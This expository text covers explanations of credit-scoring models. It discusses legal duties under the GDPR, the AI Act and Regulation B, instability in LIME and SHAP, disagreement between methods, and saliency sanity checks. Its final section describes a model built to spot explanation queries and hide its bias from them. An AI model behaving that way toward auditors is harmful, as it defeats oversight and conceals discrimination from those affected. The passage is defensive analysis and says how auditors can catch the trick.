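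**The auditor** needs to see patterns across thousands of decisions. She might take 10,000 past applications, change only the postcode in each, and count how many decisions flip. If 600 do, she has evidence that reading individual refusal letters could not have given her. Zero flips would not show that the network is fair, because income could also be a proxy for ethnicity. A false alarm would mean some further investigation, but false reassurance is much worse, since the bank could then keep treating a whole group unfairly with an auditor's approval. She therefore has good reason to distrust explanations that the bank selected and computed, and to insist on running the model herself.

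**The applicant** needs to see the record the bank used if she wants to check its facts. To challenge the refusal, she needs the real reasons, including any the bank would prefer not to mention. To plan another application, she needs a counterfactual she can act on. A false reason would hurt her most. If the letter gives late payments as the reason when the network relied on postcode, she may wait two years for the late payments to drop out of the record, be refused again, and never discover that she had grounds for a discrimination complaint. Even a true counterfactual could stop being true if the bank retrains its network while she waits.

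The people who most need an accurate explanation are the least able to check it. An engineer can test a rough explanation and discard it if it is wrong, but an applicant cannot run the network, so the explanation she gets has to be right the first time. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that lay people can make do with less precise explanations than experts. An applicant may need a shorter explanation than an engineer does, but it has to be more accurate.

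### When serving one person fails another

Suppose the bank tells every refused applicant the debt-to-income ratio at which it would have lent. Some pay off debts, as the bank would like. Others clear the debts the bank can see by borrowing from a relative who doesn't report the loan. Their ratio falls but their risk does not, so low risk scores become less reliable for the loan officer. The disclosure helps these applicants but makes the officer's job harder, and other borrowers may pay higher interest to cover the defaults.

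Langer and colleagues describe the same problem in recruitment, where candidates who understand how a selection test works may be able to game it. How serious the problem is depends on how easily people can manipulate the feature being explained. An applicant cannot easily fake her repayment history in the bank's own records, so the bank loses little by telling her that late payments counted against her. Banks that refuse to explain anything because of gaming treat every feature as if it were as easy to manipulate as the debt-to-income ratio.

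Langer and other colleagues found a different conflict in an earlier experiment. Participants who were given additional information about an automated system for selecting staff found it more transparent but accepted it less. This result would please a regulator who wanted transparency, but not a company that wanted acceptance. The company may not have a legitimate complaint, however, if people had accepted the system only because they did not know how it judged them.

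Sometimes the conflict is only over attention and money. Dhar and colleagues describe a hospital model that estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The hospital has little to spend on explanations, so the designers build for the clinician, who sees a bar chart of the factors behind each estimate. They point out that this choice, though it looks sensible, leaves the patient without an explanation.

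Preece and colleagues suggest serving several groups at once by dividing an explanation into layers. The deepest layer connects the output to the model's internal states, for developers and theorists. The middle layer shows that the output is based on sensible features, and the top layer gives users and ethicists broader assurance about how the system behaves. For a wildlife camera that identifies a gorilla, the layers might be a map of the influential pixels, labels showing that those pixels depict a gorilla's features, and examples showing that the system does not mistake people for gorillas.

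Because the layers are linked, a bank would find it harder to give its auditor and its customers conflicting explanations. But someone would still have to decide who may see which layer, so the dispute over gaming would remain. Each layer is also a translation of the one below, so it can introduce mistakes.

### Who has received explanations so far

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from around thirty organisations. They found that most of the explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug their models, and that few were for the people those models affected. The interviews describe practice at the end of the 2010s. The 2026 practitioner survey had a similar result, with debugging a much more common purpose than complying with regulations, but most of its respondents were academics, so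 it is weak evidence of what banks now send their customers.

Dhar and colleagues describe an epistemic inequality in which developers get rich detail about a model's internals while patients and applicants often get vague reasons. This happens because engineers have access to the model, know how to read an attribution and save their employer money when they find a bug, whereas an applicant who receives a good explanation may use it to complain. If organisations have little incentive to explain themselves to outsiders, how much they explain depends largely on what the law requires.

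### What the European Union requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right covers decisions that a system makes without real human involvement and that affect the person significantly, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency can itself be making such a decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily.

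Lawyers disagreed for years about what "meaningful information" meant. The CJEU gave its fullest answer in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

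According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The judgment roughly fits Zednik's view, published six years earlier, that the GDPR entitles people to learn why a system judged them as it did, but not how it performs the calculation.

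If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A member state may not make a general rule that trade secrets always outweigh the customer's interests.

The judgment requires accuracy but does not specify how much. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about how such scores are usually produced. It is less clear whether they rule out approximations. Suppose the bank in the example operated in the EU and explained its refusals with a surrogate rule that matched the network for 93% of applicants. For about 70 in every 1,000 applicants, the rule would give the opposite decision to the network's, so it would hardly help them understand or challenge their own result. A counterfactual would be safer, because the bank can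 check it exactly, but it would probably not be enough on its own, since the applicant would still not know what other data the network had used.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. If such a decision significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it mainly helps when a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

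The Act was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, but it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. Applicants can be reasonably confident of relying on it from December 2027, but might have to argue that it applies before then.

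Article 86 has no separate accuracy test either. An explanation that covers the "main elements" can leave out minor factors, but one that named the wrong main factor would not be meaningful in any useful sense. The bank would also have to describe its staff's role accurately. If a loan officer followed the network's score in 99 cases out of 100, telling the applicant that the officer had made the decision would misdescribe the system's role, even if every attribution were correct.

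### What the United States requires

American law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells her how to obtain them. Congress wanted to help people correct mistakes or improve their credit. It also wanted to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to give reasons will avoid discriminatory ones.

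The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these rules to opaque models in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In an endnote, it added that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

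The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the proper use of sample refusal forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) says that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents that day and that consumers' lawyers can still use them in court.

The circular's withdrawal in 2025 did not change the law it interpreted. The demand for accuracy came from the official interpretations of Regulation B, which the circular quoted and which require a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not tick the nearest reason on a standard form if it is not the true one, or leave out a principal reason because it looks strange. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to say so, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying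 a loan. The withdrawal removed the regulator's express statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations, but it is hard to see how a lender could know that its reasons were accurate without doing something similar.

American law is therefore more explicit than the GDPR that the reasons must be true, but it requires less detail. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice listing "number of late payments" and "debt-to-income ratio" could be enough in the United States, whereas a European customer can also ask how the company used those data.

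How accurate an attribution must be for such a notice depends on how close the factors are. The refused applicant's second-largest factor was her debt-to-income ratio, at 0.12, and her third was her income, at 0.04. If the bank reports the two largest factors and each number could be wrong by up to 0.03, it will still name the right ones, because the ratio cannot fall below 0.09 and income cannot rise above 0.07. If income had contributed 0.10, the same margin of error could have put a false reason in the letter. To validate its notices, a bank would need to know the margin of error for each applicant, because an average over all its customers would not show which letters were wrong.

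## Why can two explanations of the same prediction differ?

A loan officer who asks twice why the bank's network scored an applicant at 0.70 can get two different answers, even if the network hasn't changed. *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn et al., 2025) names four sources of uncertainty in AI-assisted decisions: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human. The bank may have recorded the applicant's income wrongly or guessed a missing value. Even with perfect data, the network only approximates the relationship between the features and default. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP usually rely on random samples, so a second run can return different numbers. And two officers may read the same chart differently because one knows more statistics or dislikes risk more.

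For their 2026 review, Förster and colleagues searched for research on these four sources. They found 923 papers, kept 52 after screening and added 40 by following citations. Most of the 92 papers dealt with only one source. The labelling scheme did not force this result, because the eight annotators could assign several sources to the same paper. But the search may have contributed to it. The team searched for work on explanation methods using variants of "fidelity" and "faithful", so it may have missed papers about instability that used neither word and did not mention uncertainty.

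Studying the sources separately can hide problems that arise between them. For example, if the bank has hardly ever lent to anyone like the applicant, the applicant's score is unreliable, but someone who tested only the explanation method would find nothing wrong.

### From uncertain inputs to uncertain explanations

Chiaburu and colleagues represent an explanation as a function, e_θ(x, f), which covers three of the four sources. Errors in the applicant's record affect the input x, errors in training affect the model f, and θ is the settings of the explanation method. The function has no term for the fourth source, the person who reads the explanation.

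To estimate how far an error in x carries through to the explanation, Chiaburu and colleagues use a first-order approximation:

Var(e) ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

Here Σ contains the variances and covariances of the errors in the inputs. The Jacobian J contains the slope of each number in the explanation with respect to each input. If the errors are independent and all have variance σ², the formula reduces to σ² J Jᵀ. The same formula works for errors in the model's parameters if J contains the slopes with respect to those parameters instead.

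The applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 45%, and suppose the average is 35%. If the attribution is the network's slope times her distance from the average, and the slope is 0.012 per percentage point, the ratio's attribution is 0.012 × 10 = 0.12. Suppose the bank's record of her ratio has a standard error of 2 percentage points. This gives the attribution a standard error of 0.012 × 2 = 0.024. If the slope also has a standard error of 0.001, because another sample of past borrowers would have produced a slightly different network, that adds a second error of 0.001 × 10 = 0.010. When the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the attribution's total standard error is √(0.024² + 0.010²), or about 0.026.

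The approximation is good only if the explanation changes roughly in a straight line over the range of the errors. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this on two small neural networks, one that recognises handwritten digits and one that predicts cars' fuel consumption. They added random noise to the inputs or the weights, recomputed the explanations many times, and compared the actual spread with the spread the formula predicted. They used five attribution methods. One of them, occlusion, covers part of the input and records how the output changes. The other four use gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs.

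When the team added noise to the weights, the forecast matched the actual spread for every method. But they changed only the final layer's weights, 64 in one network and 640 in the other, so this is limited evidence about what would happen if a bank retrained its whole network.

Noise in the inputs gave mixed results. The forecast was accurate for occlusion on both tasks and for two of the gradient methods on the cars. The other two gradient methods gave explanations of the cars that did not change under small amounts of noise. Chiaburu and colleagues think this is probably because the network is made of linear pieces, so its slopes stay constant until the noise moves a car from one piece to another. They conclude from their experiments that XAI methods often fail to propagate uncertainty reliably. That seems harsh in this case, because an explanation that reports a slope should stay constant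 where the slope does.

With the digits, all four gradient methods had the opposite problem. The spread of the explanations stayed high however little noise the team added, although the formula predicted that it would shrink towards zero. This minimum spread disappeared when the team removed the network's ReLU activations, the functions that create the joins between its linear pieces. LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, have a similar minimum spread, but theirs arises because they draw random samples of their own. Chiaburu and colleagues left this randomness, which belongs to θ, out of their analysis.

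### How LIME produces an attribution

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model near a single prediction. To explain the applicant's score, the software:

1. Perturbs her record, producing many altered copies. It changes each feature independently, so a copy may combine a very high income with a debt-to-income ratio that few high earners have.
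2. Queries the network, which returns a score for each copy.
3. Weights the copies, so that those most like her real record count most.
4. Fits a linear model to the scores and returns its slopes as the explanation.

The fourth step is a weighted regression. The software chooses the slopes b₁, b₂, … and a constant b₀ that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ · [ f(zᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ ]²

where zᵢ is an altered record, zᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that record, wᵢ is its weight and f(zᵢ) is the network's score for it. LIME also limits how many features can have a slope other than zero, since a list of forty would be hard to read.

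Suppose the true local slopes are 0.05 for late payments and 0.03 for the debt-to-income ratio, with each feature measured in standard deviations. LIME would return these slopes if it could draw unlimited samples. The network is not linear, so its scores scatter around the fitted model with a standard deviation of 0.2. For simplicity, assume all samples have equal weight.

With 100 samples, each slope has a standard error of about 0.2/√100 = 0.02. The true difference between the slopes is 0.02, and the standard error of the estimated difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028. LIME ranks the two slopes in the wrong order when the estimated difference is more than 0.71 standard errors below the true difference, which happens in about 24% of runs. An officer who ran LIME twice would get two different rankings about 36% of the time.

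| Altered records | Standard error of each slope | Runs with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Fewer than one in a billion |

The bank can therefore remove this kind of disagreement by running more queries. If it cannot run more, it could at least put an interval around each slope to show the officer how close the two are. With real weights, the problem is somewhat worse than it appears in the table, because copies far from the applicant's record hardly count, and 10,000 copies may carry only as much information as a few hundred equally weighted ones. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a 2026 comparison of LIME and SHAP, used 5,000 altered records for each LIME explanation.

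More samples will not make two LIME runs agree if the runs use different settings. Suppose the network adds 0.11 to the score for each late payment up to three and nothing for any beyond that. The applicant has four. If LIME uses only copies with three, four or five late payments, the slope is zero, meaning that one late payment more or less makes no difference. If it gives equal weight to every number from zero to eight, the slope is about 0.04. Both slopes describe the network correctly, but over different ranges, and unlimited sampling would only make the officer more certain of each. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME's local models.

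The right width for the neighbourhood also depends on the question. An applicant who could realistically avoid one late payment needs an explanation based on a narrow neighbourhood, but an officer who wants to know why the applicant scored worse than a customer with a clean record needs one based on a wide neighbourhood.

### How SHAP produces an attribution

SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In a credit model, the features are the members and the "winnings" are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. As Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, feature i receives:

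φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all d features, S is a group of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the expected score if only the features in S are known. If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, the last bracket is how much the expected score changes when feature i is revealed just after those in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the attribution is the average change over all orders. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, which is 0.40 here.

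The bank's four features form only 16 groups, but twenty features would form more than a million, so most SHAP software approximates Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several strategies, including KernelSHAP's weighted regression, random sampling of feature combinations, and shortcuts for particular types of model.

KernelSHAP also needs a way to leave a feature out, because the network cannot run on an incomplete record. It fills the gap with values from a background sample of other people's records and averages the resulting scores. If another run draws a different background sample, KernelSHAP can produce different attributions for the same network and applicant.

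Hwang and colleagues measured how much the attributions vary. They kept each trained model fixed and explained its predictions five times, using 100 background records each time. For one high-confidence credit refusal from a German dataset, the top three features in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

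The example is probably not typical of that dataset, on which the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs for the same type of neural network. The problem was much worse on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, only 6.7% of whom got into serious arrears. There, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Hwang and colleagues think that when attributions are small and close together, small changes are enough to reorder them. The runs looked very similar when judged by the overall distance between their lists of attributions.

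A lender that has to state its principal reasons for a refusal could not reasonably ignore these reversals, although an engineer looking for a large error in the model could. Explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions, but several types of model showed the reverse on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, so the lender also cannot assume that an explanation is stable whenever the model is confident.

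Saving computing time is a weak reason to send an applicant the result of a single run. Hwang and colleagues report that one configuration took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 predictions on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, a bank could run five explanations of a refusal in under a minute. Larger background samples would also help, though they require more computation.

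### What would the model do without this feature?

Even to calculate Shapley values exactly, we must choose what it means for a feature to be missing. Suppose the bank stores the debt-to-income ratio twice, once from its own records (x₁) and once from a credit agency (x₂), and the two values are always identical. The model uses only the value from the bank's records, so f = x₁. Both features are measured in standard deviations from their average, so their average is 0, and this applicant's value is 2.

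Under the *marginal* (or interventional) definition, the software fills in a missing feature with values from other people's records, regardless of the known features. If only x₂ is known, the expected score is 0, because x₁ could come from anyone's record. Under the *conditional* definition, the software infers the missing feature from the known ones. If x₂ is 2, x₁ must also be 2, so the expected score is 2.

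| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

There are only two orders in which to reveal the features, and each counts for half. Under the marginal definition, revealing x₁ always adds 2 and revealing x₂ never adds anything, so the attributions are (2, 0). Under the conditional definition, whichever comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 1). The calculation involves no random sampling that the bank could improve, so the attributions differ only because the two definitions measure different things.

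*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the marginal and conditional definitions agree when features are uncorrelated. When features are correlated, it recommends the marginal definition for explaining the model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. This follows a distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which compared the definitions in two settings. Marginal values better guided loan applicants who wanted to change a model's prediction. For biologists looking for the features that mattered in genetic data, conditional values identified more of them when the model used few features. The biologists could get a similar benefit from marginal values by fitting a model that spreads its weight across correlated features.

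Both definitions have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional definition requires an additional model of how the features are related, which can introduce more errors. The marginal definition requires the network to score records that could not exist, such as the people in our example whose two copies of the same ratio disagree. This is harmless when f = x₁, but a neural network may behave strangely on records unlike any in its training data.

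The marginal answer is better for a notice that must state the factors a lender actually scored, because the model never uses the agency's copy and naming it would be false. An auditor may want the conditional answer. If the network relies on postcode, and postcode predicts ethnicity, conditional values can attribute part of the score to ethnicity even though changing ethnicity alone would not alter the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* explains that some researchers want this because it can expose proxies like those used in redlining, the practice of refusing services to particular neighbourhoods. But an auditor who mistook conditional values for marginal ones could wrongly accuse the bank of feeding ethnicity directly into its model.

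The bank could avoid the issue for exact copies by reporting the pair as one feature, which gets a total of 2 under either definition. Deciding which features to combine is harder when they are only partly correlated, as income and the debt-to-income ratio are.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 usually ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

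The interviewees did not mind if LIME and SHAP returned different numbers, since nearly all thought the numbers were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not the second.

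Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that are also in the same position. Suppose LIME's top three features are, in order, late payments, the debt-to-income ratio and income, while SHAP's are late payments, income and postcode. They share two of the three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only late payments are in the same position, so rank agreement is 0.33.

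They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings in several cases, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which has twenty features, than on the defendants' data, which has seven. For the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 in most comparisons.

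Too few samples cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the team increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than earlier work recommended. For the defendants' data, KernelSHAP covered all 128 combinations of the seven features, so it calculated the Shapley values exactly. The methods sometimes agreed. On the photographs, where the features were large regions of the image, the LIME and KernelSHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.90. But when gradient methods ranked individual pixels, the correlation between two of them was only 0.001.

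### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Their reasons fell into three main themes:

- One method was inherently better, for example because it had a stronger theory or a more recent paper (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
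- LIME or SHAP was better suited to data in tables (23%).

When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input. This preference is better evidence of KernelSHAP's reputation than of its accuracy. Choosing by intuition is worse than relying on reputation, because it could have led a doctor to reject the true explanation of the pneumonia model.

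The paper's most quoted result is that in 86% of responses, practitioners either used arbitrary heuristics or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from only the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to nearly 100%. Some of the rules of thumb, such as preferring well-founded theory, may also have been reasonable rather than arbitrary.

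### When is disagreement a problem?

Two explanations can rank features differently while both are exactly right. The earlier linear example had slopes of 0.05 for late payments and 0.03 for the debt-to-income ratio. Suppose a different applicant has an average number of late payments but a ratio two standard deviations above average. A method that reports slopes ranks late payments first, because 0.05 is greater than 0.03. SHAP ranks the ratio first, because it contributes 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 to the score while late payments contribute 0.05 × 0 = 0. The rankings differ because a slope measures how fast the score changes with a feature, while a Shapley value measures how much the feature moves this applicant's score away from the average.

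*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of the reported disagreement is of this kind, and that we should expect methods that calculate different quantities to disagree. It proposes that an analyst first confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. She then compares how each method defines a missing feature and which baseline it measures from. Next, she checks each result against a run with many more samples. She should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

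Another cause is how a method divides effects that depend on several features at once. Suppose late payments and a high debt-to-income ratio add 0.10 to the score together, but neither adds anything alone. SHAP gives each feature 0.05. PredDiff, a method that removes one feature at a time, gives each 0.10, because removing either one eliminates the whole effect. An officer comparing only the numbers might think one method was wrong. *GRANITE* (2026), which provides a framework for finding where explanation methods agree, traces disagreement to how methods handle these interactions and how they handle correlated features.

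These papers weaken the most alarming reading of Krishna and colleagues' results, that at least one of any two conflicting explanations must be wrong. The practical problem remains, because an applicant who receives a list of "main reasons" usually does not know which question it answers, and the person who sent it may not know either. An analyst can use the procedure in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to find out why two methods differ, but she still has to decide which question matters to the applicant.

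A better method will probably not remove the need to choose. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Han and colleagues that no single attribution method can approximate every model faithfully everywhere. A method that describes the network well near the applicant's record may describe it badly further away, as the two LIME neighbourhoods showed.

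*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead. Developers normally train a network only to predict accurately. The paper adds agreement between explanation methods as a second training objective, which lets developers control how much disagreement to accept. This could be useful if the resulting network is easier to describe. However, the bank would have to replace its existing network, and agreement would not prove the explanations correct, since two methods can make the same mistake.

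### Equally good models with different explanations

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. A bank could usually have trained many other models that predict default about equally well, and the reasons for the applicant's prediction would have differed in some of them. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

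In the example of the duplicated debt-to-income ratio, suppose one bank uses the model f = x₁, another uses g = x₂, and a third uses the average of the two. Because the copies are always identical, the three models give every real applicant the same score, and no test on real records could distinguish them. Yet their marginal Shapley values for our applicant are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), while the conditional values are (1, 1) for all three. Conditional explanations are therefore more consistent across these equally good models, but only because they do not show which copy a model uses.

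This can also happen with real models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models whose predictions agree and finds that their attributions can still differ. It puts much of the difference down to the hypothesis class, the general form of model the developer chose, such as a linear model or a collection of decision trees. A developer might choose that form for convenience, without realising that it affects the reasons people will receive.

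Retraining the same type of model can change the reasons too. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of retraining a model with a different random seed to the effect of keeping the model and resampling the background records. Retraining generally changed the reasons more on the two small datasets (988 loan applicants and 392 medical patients), while resampling changed them more on the two large ones (about 45,000 people each). This suggests that a small lender should worry more about which model it trained, and a large one about its explanation software. The experiment did not fully separate the sources of randomness, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

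Multiplicity also affects interpretable models. Förster and colleagues note that linear models, shallow decision trees and rule-based systems can all give different but equally plausible explanations, depending on the training data and the developer's settings. For example, a bank might find two scorecards that are equally accurate on past borrowers. Both use late payments, but one also uses the debt-to-income ratio, while the other uses time in the current job. If both scorecards reject an applicant, the second reason given would depend on which one the bank used.

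Each scorecard's explanation is still exact, which is an advantage over a neural network, whose attributions could change even after the bank had chosen a model. But the applicant cannot learn from the scorecard alone whether her debts make her a bad risk, because the bank could have predicted default just as well without looking at them.

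## Can a consistent explanation still misdescribe the model?

Suppose the bank keeps one network, one explanation method and one set of settings, and draws enough samples for repeated runs to give the same result. The applicant would then get the same reasons however often she asked, but they could still be false.

### The right decisions for the wrong reason

Imagine that the network has learned to decide by postcode alone. It refuses everyone from half of the city's postcodes and lends to everyone from the other half. People in the refused postcodes are mostly poorer, so an analyst at the bank finds that a simple surrogate rule, "refuse anyone with an income below £32,000", reproduces most of the decisions. Her 1,000 applicants divide as follows:

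| | Income below £32,000 | Income of £32,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode the network refuses | 475 | 25 |
| Postcode the network accepts | 25 | 475 |

The rule agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. The analyst would get the same figure every time she repeated the comparison on these records. Yet income plays no part in the network's decisions. She could discover this by moving each applicant's income to the other side of £32,000 and leaving the postcode unchanged. The network would make the same decisions as before, while the rule would reverse all its decisions. The two would then agree only on the 50 applicants on whom they had originally disagreed, so fidelity would fall to 5%.

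A high fidelity score on real applicants shows that the rule predicts the network's output well for people like them. To test faithfulness, the analyst needs records in which income and postcode don't follow their usual correlation, and these are rare among real applicants.

Rudin's objection, that a surrogate without errors could replace the model, concerns the 50 applicants on whom the rule and the network disagree. It holds for a surrogate that covers the whole model, but one fitted only to applicants close to this one could be perfectly accurate there and still not replace the network, because it gives no decisions for anyone else. The bank can also easily find the 50 errors by running both the rule and the network on each applicant, and can withhold the explanation when they disagree. But the other 950 explanations would pass this check because they match the network's decisions, and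 they cause most of the harm in this example because every one gives a false reason.

Rudin thinks a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, involved this mistake. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such a model a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation. The summary would still be important, because if black defendants receive higher scores than white defendants, that disparity exists whatever inputs produced it. But someone who wanted to remove the disparity would need to know which inputs those were.

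### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

Image classifiers are often explained with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. There is no correct map to compare it with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead erased what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests, run on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the map at each stage with the original. The second shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained network.

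Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. A person could still make out the photographed bird in their maps after several blocks of layers were scrambled, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, lost their relationship to the original signs almost immediately.

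Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. A map that only traces outlines in the photograph would be very stable, and a viewer may find it convincing because it outlines the bird, even though the outline doesn't depend on the network's training.

Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map would probably think the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons. She criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label.

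*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, even an untrained network's map may highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps then highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so its failure on the original test does not show that its maps never reflect the model.

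Passing the weight test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps from before and after the weights were changed, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because meaningless maps can also pass. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels accordingly, and its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed. To find out whether a region matters, a researcher has to alter that region and see whether the output changes.

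### Hiding a biased model

A developer can also make an explanation wrong on purpose. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial records, many of which combine values that seldom occur together in real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this with a three-part model. A detector classifies each record as real or artificial. Records that look real go to a biased classifier that uses only race or gender, and the rest go to a harmless classifier that uses some unrelated feature.

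The model therefore discriminates against real people but not when an explanation method queries it. Slack and colleagues built such models for data on criminal defendants, crime in different communities and German loan applicants. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations on all three datasets. *SHLIME* (2025) proposed a way to foil such attacks.

More samples would not help an auditor here, because the model would treat every additional artificial record in the same harmless way. It would be better for her to ignore the explanations and compare the model's decisions for real men and real women, where the developer cannot hide the bias without removing it. The bias in these experiments was total, so this comparison would have exposed it immediately. A subtler bias would be harder to find, since men and women who apply for loans may also differ in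 income or debts.

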